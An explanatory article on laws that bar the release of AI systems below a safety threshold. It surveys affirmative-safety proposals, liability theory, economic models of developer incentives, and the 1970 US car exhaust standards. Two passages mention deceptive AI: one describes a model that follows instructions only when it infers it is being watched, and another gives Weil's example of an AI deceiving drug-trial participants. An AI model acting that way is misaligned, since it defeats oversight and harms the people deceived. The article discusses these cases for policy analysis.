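# Laws that forbid the release of AI systems below a safety threshold, and whether they make developers do safety work

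## What a deployment threshold is and why it might produce safety work

A deployment threshold is a rule that forbids a company from releasing an AI system until someone has shown that the system meets a stated level of safety. Release, or deployment, means making the system available to people outside the company that built it, so the rule does not cover internal use, such as a developer using its own model for research. Other industries have long had similar rules. A drug maker in the United States may not sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, and an airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate. Since about 2023, researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed such rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and other high-risk AI (AI whose failure or misuse could do serious harm).

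Supporters expect such a rule to keep dangerous systems off the market. Many also expect it to make developers do safety work they would otherwise skip or postpone, because developers can't earn revenue from a system until that work succeeds. Critics answer that nobody can measure the required level of safety, that companies will evade the rule or get the threshold lowered, or that release is the wrong moment to check.

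### What such a rule has to settle

A deployment threshold ("the bar" for short) is a level of safety that an AI system must meet before it can be released. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) gives the example of a regulator requiring a developer to show that its practices keep the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. AI laws also use coverage thresholds, which determine whether a rule applies to a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold measured a model's size, so a harmless model could exceed it, and the order did not forbid the release of models that did.

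Anyone who drafts such a rule has to decide which systems it covers, how safe they must be, what counts as proof, and who judges the proof.

A rule's coverage usually starts from computing power, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes as the common first measure for identifying models that need more scrutiny. The stage of a model's life that the rule covers also matters. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) says a government could license the computing cluster, the training run or the release, or could license only the release but attach conditions on how the developer trained the model. Smith warns that a rule confined to release may miss earlier dangers, such as the theft of a model from a poorly secured cluster.

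Wasil and colleagues suggest an acceptable probability for each kind of risk. They propose 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation. They offer these figures only as illustrations and don't specify a time period, so a developer could not yet tell whether it complied. The nuclear rule they use as a precedent is more exact, requiring an American reactor design to show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Raman and colleagues doubt that estimates for rare catastrophes can provide a clear threshold, because the plausible range is so wide. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they instead set a capability threshold, which a tester can at least try to measure. A model crosses it when it is substantially more useful to an attacker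 than the archives, papers and manuals already available.

Proof comes largely from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. One common type, the uplift study, compares how far people get with a dangerous task with and without the model's help. A safety case is broader than an evaluation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

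The main choice about who judges whether a system meets the threshold is between pre-release approval by a public authority and self-assessment by the developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the approval version as a licensing framework in which developers would have to make a safety case for release. An intermediate option is for independent evaluators to examine a developer or its models, sometimes with a government license and usually at the developer's expense. All of these arrangements face a shortage of competent judges. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities and is scarce in the federal government.

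### Who has to prove what

The most important feature of a deployment threshold is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its system is safe. Without a threshold, the developer can release the system unless the state, or an injured person in court, shows that it is dangerous. Who bears the burden hardly matters when the evidence is clear, but it decides the outcome when there is little evidence, as is often the case with a new frontier model.

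In 2023, two groups that campaign on AI risk, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* for a federal license that no advanced AI system could get "unless the developer can demonstrate it is ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. A bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted in 2026 would instead put the burden of proof on the government. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of very large harm before anyone could halt it.

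Wasil and colleagues describe what the developer's burden could involve under an approach they call "affirmative safety." A regulator names the categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and the developer presents a positive case that its system stays below those levels. Having no known dangers is not enough, because they consider a poorly understood system a source of risk in itself. They divide the technical evidence into behavioral evidence about a model's outputs (including outputs under deliberate attack), cognitive evidence about its internal workings, and developmental evidence about how the developer built it. They also include evidence about how well the company guards the model against theft, whether its staff take safety problems seriously, and how fast it could respond to an emergency.

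One of their proposed tests would require a developer to distinguish between two models that give identical answers, one that follows the developer's instructions and one that does so only when it infers that an evaluator is paying attention. The developer would have to look inside the models to tell them apart. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internals of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier models. The strongest form of the proposal therefore required proof that no developer could then supply. Critics may call this effectively a ban, while supporters may answer that the requirement would lead to the invention of the missing methods.

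The same choice about how to treat doubt arises when a developer compares trial results with the bar. Raman and colleagues note that the developer can use either its average estimate of a model's uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies. Suppose the bar is a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success at some dangerous task, and a small trial puts the rise at 10, with an interval from 0 to 25. The model passes if the developer uses the average, but fails if it uses the upper end. In the second case the developer needs a larger trial, which Raman and colleagues recommend whenever the interval overlaps the bar. The stricter reading therefore gives the developer a financial reason to do research that reduces the uncertainty.

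### The incentive claim

Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy under which it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and holds a model back until matching safeguards are ready. Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training, discussed the policy in May 2024 in an interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published as *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*. He said the policy "aligns commercial incentives with safety goals" because a missing safeguard now blocks revenue, so the safety teams feel the same pressure as the product teams. Joseph also liked that the policy's test is "Did we succeed?" rather than how much the company spent or how hard it tried.

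When asked whether this had changed anything inside the company, Joseph said that someone from a safety team asked about once a week when the next level of capability would arrive, because that was their deadline. He also said that 8 percent of staff worked on security. This is a senior employee's testimony, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the 8 percent, so it shows that staff felt pressure but not how much work the pressure added. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Joseph acknowledged that it relied on good faith and that strict requirements would eventually need regulation.

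The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that nobody has invented adequate safeguards for some capabilities that may arrive soon, a problem that would also apply to a law. The revenue developers could earn by releasing a blocked system may lead them to invent safeguards sooner, but it may also lead them to fund a campaign to lower the threshold.

Raman and colleagues argue that explicit thresholds set by governments "can incentivize rigorous evaluations and responsible innovation". They expect developers to release models in phases and compete on the strength of their safety cases, which customers worried about their own liability would value. They are predicting this, and give no data on how developers have behaved. They also warn that if any detectable rise in a dangerous capability counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason to measure badly. They propose responding to small rises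 with more testing and prohibiting release only for substantial ones.

Some advocates of a long halt to frontier development argue that if governments agreed on a pause of several years, a great many people, not only developers, would start working on safety, partly to unlock the economic value that the pause had frozen. Others reply that a pause would more likely be short and fragile, and that much of the useful research needs access to the models that would be paused. Economists' models give qualified support to the general idea that restrictions lead to safety work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a moderate safety rule raises investment in safety, while an overly strict one may drive the provider of the underlying model out of the market.

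### Why damages after the harm may not be enough

Developers already have a legal reason to be careful, since people injured by their systems can sue. The case for a rule that applies before release depends on when the threat of a lawsuit is not enough. Shavell (1983) worked out when this happens in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*.

In Shavell's model a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the firm minimizes

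x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that has only lawsuits to fear sees a smaller sum. Victims sue with probability q, which may be well below 1 if the harm is widely spread or hard to trace, and the firm cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

If a firm has $10 billion in assets, could do $100 billion of harm, and has an even chance of avoiding a lawsuit, it will take only as much care as if the harm were $5 billion.

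Shavell's alternative is a minimum level of care that every firm must meet before it may operate, which is close to a deployment threshold. Having few assets or a good chance of escaping suit no longer weakens a firm's incentive to take care. But the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms, not which firm is which, so it sets one standard for the average firm, which leads more dangerous firms to take too little care and safer ones too much. Regulation works better than liability when the probability of suit (q) or the firm's assets (y) are low, or when firms are much alike. Over a wide middle range it is best to use both, though liability adds nothing once the fear of lawsuits is weak enough. When both are used, the standard can be lower than it would be alone, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it.

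How well this fits AI depends on the size of the harm. American bills typically define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers could pay for an accident at the bottom of that range, though none could pay for a pandemic. But in Shavell's analysis, the regulator also knows how much a given amount of care reduces the risk, and nobody knows that for frontier models.

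In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses this gap to defend liability. Weil argues that an approval system needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree, whereas liability needs no agreement in advance because developers pay for whatever harm occurs, including kinds that no regulator foresaw. Weil also argues that once a regulator has approved a system, the developer has little further reason to improve it. This second objection applies to any threshold that a product has to meet only once.

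Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that ordinary damages cannot cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, and proposes to charge developers for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim should also collect $20 million in punitive damages. Weil concedes that current doctrine is an obstacle because it requires malice or recklessness, and that the scheme fails if catastrophes come without smaller warnings. Weil would also have legislatures require insurance, so that a developer who could neither persuade an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy. This requirement is a deployment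 threshold judged by an insurer, and Weil admits that it is a hybrid.

Liability may also discourage safety work. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence law as the main form of liability for AI but argues that developers who fear being sued may avoid investigating and disclosing new risks. Because society relies on developers to find these risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that there is an urgent need for pre-release rules, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developers' investigations. A deployment threshold could reverse the incentive, because a developer that had not looked for risks would have no evidence that its system met the threshold. This would work only if whoever reviews the evidence can tell a thorough investigation from a shallow one.

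Carmakers, drug companies, aircraft builders and some AI developers have worked under actual safety thresholds, so their experience can help test these arguments. The questions for each are what the threshold was, who judged whether a product met it, whether safety work followed, and what the threshold failed to stop.

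## What economic models predict when safety below a minimum is forbidden

Economists and computer scientists have modeled how profit-seeking companies would respond to a safety minimum. These models leave out much of what makes AI hard to regulate, but they show which conditions must hold for a minimum to lead to more safety work, and when it could lead to less.

### One developer and one bar

Suppose a developer cannot release a system until it passes a safety test. Let V be what the developer gains by releasing the system, and suppose that extra safety work costing C would raise the probability of passing by Δp. A developer that cares only about profit will do the work if

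Δp · V > C.

In an invented example, a release is worth $10 billion and the safety work costs $1 billion. If the work raises the chance of meeting the threshold from 10 percent to 60 percent, it adds $5 billion in expected revenue, so the developer pays for it. If the work raises the chance only from 1 percent to 3 percent, it adds $200 million, so the developer doesn't do it.

If the bar is so high that a developer is unlikely to pass with any amount of safety work it can afford, Δp is close to zero and the bar motivates no safety work. Δp is also zero if the system already passes, so the developer has no reason to make it safer, as Weil objected. The bar has the most effect on a developer whose system fails but could pass at a reasonable cost.

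Whether a threshold is out of reach depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Suppose the $1 billion that raises the chance of meeting it from 1 percent to 3 percent also produces a method that would let another $1 billion raise it to 60 percent. The two steps together cost $2 billion and add $5.9 billion in expected value, so a patient developer would take the first. Supporters who expect a demanding threshold to lead to inventions are counting on developers to reason this way. But if rivals can copy the method for free, each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

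V includes only what the developer loses by failing, so it can be less than the system's full value. If a system would earn $10 billion after passing, but the developer could still earn $4 billion after failing by selling it abroad or using it internally, V is $6 billion.

The same inequality applies to any spending that raises the chance of passing, whether or not it makes the system safer. The developer would rather spend $200 million on training the system for that particular test, or on lobbying for an easier one, than $1 billion on real safety work if both raised the chance of passing to 60 percent. Firms may also deliberately under-invest in safety so that the regulator has to give way, a concern that also arose over American limits on car exhaust.

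Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the basic result for many developers in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, reaching the safety minimum costs a known amount. The regulator blocks the system of any developer that spends less, and spending more brings no extra benefit. Each developer therefore spends exactly that amount if its release is worth more, and otherwise submits nothing. If reaching the minimum costs $3 billion (again an invented figure), developers with releases worth $5 billion and $10 billion both spend $3 billion, while a developer with a release worth $2 billion submits nothing.

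Bornstein and colleagues propose adding a reward to give developers a reason to exceed the minimum. The regulator would compare passing systems in pairs and give the developer of the safer one a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review. The bonus would also draw in some developers who would otherwise not take part. In simulations, the scheme raised compliance by about 20 percent and participation by about 15 percent compared with a minimum alone. The sizes of these gains depend on how much the researchers assumed each simulated developer would value a release.

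Bornstein and colleagues assume that a single number captures safety and that the developer and the regulator measure it on the same kind of data. Developers in their model can therefore aim for the exact minimum, knowing they will pass. With a less reliable test, some would aim higher. Suppose a system that just meets the minimum has a 90 percent chance of passing, and spending another $300 million on safety would raise this to 98 percent. If the release is worth $10 billion, the extra work adds $800 million in expected value, so the developer builds in a margin. But if the test result hardly depends on how safe the system is, the incentive to do safety work disappears.

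### A general developer and a specialist

For many AI products, one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. A regulator has to decide which of them must meet the minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this choice can determine whether a rule raises or lowers safety.

In the simplest form of the model, safety is a number that starts at 0. The general developer raises it to some level g, at a cost of g². The specialist then raises it further to a final level f, at a cost of (f − g)². The product earns revenue equal to f, so customers pay more for a safer product. In this version, the two companies split the revenue equally.

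Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. It therefore adds 0.25, whatever the starting level. The general developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company receives revenue of 0.25, pays a cost of 0.0625, and earns a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law forbids the specialist to sell a product with safety below 0.49 and requires nothing of the general developer. If the general developer invests nothing, the specialist has to do all the safety work, at a cost of 0.2401. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a profit of 0.0049 and goes ahead. The general developer receives 0.245 without investing, up from 0.1875 before the law. The product's final safety is 0.49 with the law, compared with 0.5 without it.

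Without the rule, the general developer could not profit from leaving out safety. The specialist would have added only 0.25 regardless, so the final product would have been less safe and both developers would have earned less revenue. The rule forces the specialist to replace the missing safety. With these costs, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in the same way, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety.

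This example fixes the revenue split at half. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The general developer's share then rises to about 88 percent and that developer invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated level backfires for any fixed split that gives both companies a share.

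If the law requires the general developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives revenue of 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Although both companies gain, they need a law because the general developer has to invest first. Once the general developer has brought the model to 0.5, the specialist earns 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised. The general developer would then be left with 0.125, less than it earned with no agreement, so it does not invest 0.5. Minimums on both companies make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

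The formulas in the paper give these results for an equal split:

| Minimum required by law | General developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the general developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
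| 1 for the specialist | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A high minimum for the specialist alone also brings safety to 1, but the general developer takes all the profit. If both companies face a minimum, minimums of 0.75 and 1.5 would triple the unregulated level of safety and leave each company with a profit of 0.1875. If the final minimum is above 2, the companies abandon the product, because the work costs more than the product earns however they divide it.

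The rule can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they did not, the general developer would have invested nothing in safety before the rule, so the rule could not reduce its investment. All of the results also depend on a regulator that measures safety exactly and stops every violation. If inspectors instead caught half of the violations and took the specialist's revenue when they did, and the general developer still invested nothing, the specialist facing the 0.49 minimum would earn more by violating it. Adding only 0.125 of safety would give it an expected profit of 0.0156, compared with 0.0049 for complying.

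### Specialists that compete with one another

The specialists in that model have no rivals. Tsoy, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, instead studies one provider whose AI model several competing firms build into their products, and finds no backfiring. In one of Tsoy's examples, travel agencies use the same AI model for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by collecting more training data.

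Tsoy's result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because of how firms respond when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, a firm keeps adding data until another example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens at a total of 100 units of data. If the provider's work is worth 40 units, the firm adds 60, and if the provider does nothing, the firm adds 100. A rule that requires 90 units changes nothing, because the firm would reach 100 anyway, so the rule gives the provider no new opportunity to shift work to the firm. A rule that requires 120 raises the total to 120, and Tsoy proves that the provider does not cut its own contribution in response. A minimum for the provider alone cannot reduce total safety either.

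Whether a weak minimum backfires in practice therefore depends on whether specialists would voluntarily make up for a provider's carelessness. Neither paper has data on this.

In Tsoy's model, competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because its fees bring it only part of the benefit of a safer AI model. A moderate minimum for the provider can therefore raise both safety and the industry's total profit. A strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market, and strict rules for the firms could lead them to stop using the AI model.

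Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough that nobody breaks the rule. The model also covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, which become predictably rarer as training data grows. It does not cover catastrophes, and a travel agency's interest in its reputation is a weak guide to how much a developer would spend to prevent one.

### Races to be first

Developers may also skip safety work to reach a large prize before their rivals. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced a model of such a race, which they and others have since extended. Two teams develop AI over many rounds. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. The winner takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything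 it has gained. Over time, teams copy the strategies of those that do better.

If the race is short and the prize is large, two numbers decide the outcome. One is the speed of an unsafe team, s, compared with a speed of 1 for a safe team. The other is the probability, p, that an unsafe team suffers a disaster. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. The teams are therefore better off if both are safe when

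p > 1 − 1/s.

An individual team is harder to persuade. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total before counting speed and risk. As a result, safe behavior spreads by itself only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are at 33 percent and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the teams are careful without a rule. Between the two, they race even though they would all do better by being safe, so a rule helps. Below 33 percent, the teams gain more from faster progress than they lose from disasters, so a rule that slows them down leaves them worse off. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) concludes that only the middle range needs regulation.

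*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. If the punishment is strong enough to stop an unsafe team completely, safe behavior prevails throughout that middle range of risk, even when the punisher has to stop too. At lower levels of risk, however, strong punishment also suppresses worthwhile development. Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid this problem.

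A regulator could avoid over-regulation by applying sanctions only when the risk is high enough, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage of skipping safety work in advance, when there is little evidence about either. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting each team offer to commit to safety before the race. If both commit, either the other team or an outside institution can punish a team that breaks its commitment. Nobody punishes a team that openly refuses to commit, but teams willing to commit race against it at full speed.

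A team that refuses to commit to safety can no longer win easily by racing a careful rival, because the rival races as well. Ignoring the small cost of making the commitment, each team is choosing between a race where both are safe and one where both are unsafe, so the better choice for one team is also the better choice for the teams together. In the simulations, openly unsafe teams dominated at low risk, teams that kept and enforced their commitments dominated in the lower part of the middle range, and safe teams dominated above that. When punishment was less effective, some teams committed and then cheated, so the scheme still depends on someone being able to see whether a team takes precautions.

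"Over-regulation" also has a narrow meaning in these models, because a disaster wipes out the unsafe team's winnings but harms no one outside the race. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize (an invented figure), safe development would be better for society once the risk passed about 3 percent, instead of 33 percent. The teams would still race until the risk reached 78 percent. For catastrophic risks, a rule therefore helps over a much wider range than the published boundaries suggest.

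Han and colleagues note that a vaccine developer can collect its prize only after the authorities approve the vaccine, while an AI developer can usually just deploy. A deployment threshold would remove that difference. If an unsafe team loses as much from a refusal as from a disaster, the threshold has the same effect as additional disaster risk, and the combined chance of losing everything has to exceed 78 percent before the teams choose safety. With a 5 percent risk of disaster, the threshold would have to stop about 77 percent of unsafe systems, and the teams would continue to race if it stopped only half.

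*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes this kind of model for assuming that the winner takes everything and for ignoring the social setting in which developers work. Companies can cooperate, for example by sharing safety benchmarks or testing each other's systems. If second place is profitable too, developers gain less by skimping on safety, and a lower safety threshold may be enough.

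*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Those three levels fall in the three ranges of the race model, so if the model's boundaries carried over to the game, players should have been much more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent. The experiment found no significant difference between those two groups, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices.

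In further analyses not planned in advance, the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so, and when they had fallen behind. The participants were individuals playing a short game, so the result may not apply to companies with boards and lawyers. Still, it suggests that increasing the penalty for a violation may achieve less than assuring each developer that its rivals must meet the same safety threshold.

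Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without a law. In their model, safety methods improve at a steady rate. If the leading AI system becomes more capable than those methods can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, permanent all-out racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

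In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, two evenly matched firms each earn, relative to their starting profits, 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340, so it races too. A law that held both firms to the safe pace would leave both better off, as minimums on both companies do in Laufer and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot be used to predict whether such a law would produce more safety research, because in it safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do.

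In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, once the rival has deployed its AI system. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break from the safe pace, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can react. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. A safety minimum that held back releases without revealing what developers had built internally could lengthen the delay and make restraint harder to sustain.

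## Car exhaust limits in the United States after 1970

A technology-forcing standard is a legal limit that existing technology cannot meet, so firms must invent a way to comply. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example, according to the research organization Equitable Growth (2016). It barred the sale of new cars from the 1975 model year onward unless their exhaust was about 90 percent cleaner, and in 1970 nobody had a proven way to build such a car. An AI deployment threshold that required safety methods nobody has invented yet would work the same way, so the carmakers' response is a good test of whether a ban on sale leads firms to invent the missing technology.

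### What Congress required

Before 1970, federal exhaust limits could require only what existing technology could achieve, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. The responsible cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that the state of the art "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, as the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) recounts. From that year the industry was under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, which according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* forbade the companies to share research on emission controls.

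The 1970 law required emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide to fall by 90 percent from the 1970 limits by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides to fall by 90 percent from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted these cuts into limits in grams per mile and judged whether cars met them. Before selling a model, the maker had to show on prototypes that the cars' exhaust would stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

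Congress also allowed a single one-year extension, which one senator called a "realistic escape hatch." To get it, a company had to show that it had made every good-faith effort and that effective technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, and it could not grant the extension if a National Academy of Sciences study indicated that the technology existed.

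### From "impossible" to the catalytic converter

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In the spring of 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied for the extension. The EPA collected data on 500 test cars. Only one met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and no car had yet run the full 50,000 miles.

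William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the extension anyway, based on a forecast. EPA staff predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a wear factor. The four American companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit found the forecast unreliable. For Ford, the EPA had used wear factors of about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. For General Motors, the EPA had calculated how cars without catalytic converters would perform with a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

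In February 1973 the court told Ruckelshaus to decide again and to give more weight to the danger of wrongly refusing an extension than to the danger of wrongly granting one. The judges reasoned that a year's delay would do little environmental harm because the 1974 limits already required large cuts. They thought a mistaken refusal could put many people out of work, and could even make the air dirtier if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

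The technology had improved by the second decision, in April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's findings. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three still met the limits at the end. EPA staff estimated that General Motors could be confident of certifying at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester 26 percent each, and Chrysler none. The figure for the whole industry was 66 percent.

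Most of the cleaner cars used a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe whose coating, usually of precious metal, helps burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Ruckelshaus now considered the converter effective, durable and reasonably cheap. The emission controls on a car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including $57 for the catalyst.

Ruckelshaus nevertheless granted the extension, mainly because of concerns about manufacturing. The industry would have needed more than ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had mass-produced them before. The carmakers had an interest in predicting trouble, so Ruckelshaus gave more weight to similar warnings from suppliers of converter parts, which stood to lose money from a delay.

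Ruckelshaus set two interim limits for 1975 in place of the full ones. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet limits that in practice required a converter on every car. The limits elsewhere were looser, and he expected most models to meet them without a converter. Each company would gain experience with converters on part of its output. The EPA also had to regulate the oil industry, because lead in gasoline coats the catalyst and stops it working. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phasedown of leaded gasoline from 1974, when the EPA required unleaded fuel for new cars with converters.

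Catalytic converters arrived on 1975 models, but the full limits did not take effect in 1976 as planned. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) describes several further delays after strong opposition from the carmakers. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile and postponed it to 1981.

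| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Full limits under the 1970 law | 0.41 (due 1975) | 3.4 (due 1975) | 0.4 (due 1976) |
| Limits after the 1977 changes | 0.41 (from 1980) | 3.4 (from 1981) | 1.0 (from 1981) |

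The carmakers met the 1981 limits with a more advanced "three-way" converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides and needs electronic engine controls. The EPA later estimated that the equipment needed for the full cuts added about $746 to the cost of a car. In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60 percent cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which brought the limit back to 0.4 grams per mile 18 years after the original deadline.

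### Did the rule cause the inventions?

Catalytic converters probably would not have spread to every new car without a rule. A converter cleans the air for everyone but does almost nothing for the person who pays for it, so carmakers could not expect customers to demand one. Earlier limits, which were tied to existing technology, had also brought only halting progress.

Lee and colleagues also looked for evidence in patents. They searched American records by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful applications that companies filed for automobile emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall mid-decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress prepared new limits.

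The researchers then tested whether patenting rose with the strictness of the rules, measured by the estimated cost of the equipment each car needed. The relationship was positive and statistically significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when the rules were strictest. It was weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had relaxed the schedule. The total number of automotive patents did not explain the pattern, so the rise in emission patents was not just part of a general increase in invention. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded to the rules. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), repeats this finding.

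The timing of the patents is more persuasive than the regression. The researchers assumed that equipment costs were constant from 1970 to 1972, so their measure of strictness hardly varies in the period that matters most. Patents also differ greatly in value. Patenting may have declined after the mid-1970s because the delays had removed the pressure to invent, or because the main inventions were already complete. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have developed the three-way converter by the middle of the decade but did not believe it could perfect the device in time.

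The law set a limit on exhaust and let the companies choose how to meet it. Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of converter. Honda designed an engine, the CVCC, that burned fuel more cleanly, and every CVCC engine that the EPA tested met the 1975 limits easily. Ruckelshaus agreed with the National Academy of Sciences that it looked like the better technology, but estimated that other companies would need well over five years to adapt their factories to it. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had hoped for new kinds of engines, but most of the industry's research went into devices that could be added to existing engines. The short deadline favored solutions that required little change to factories.

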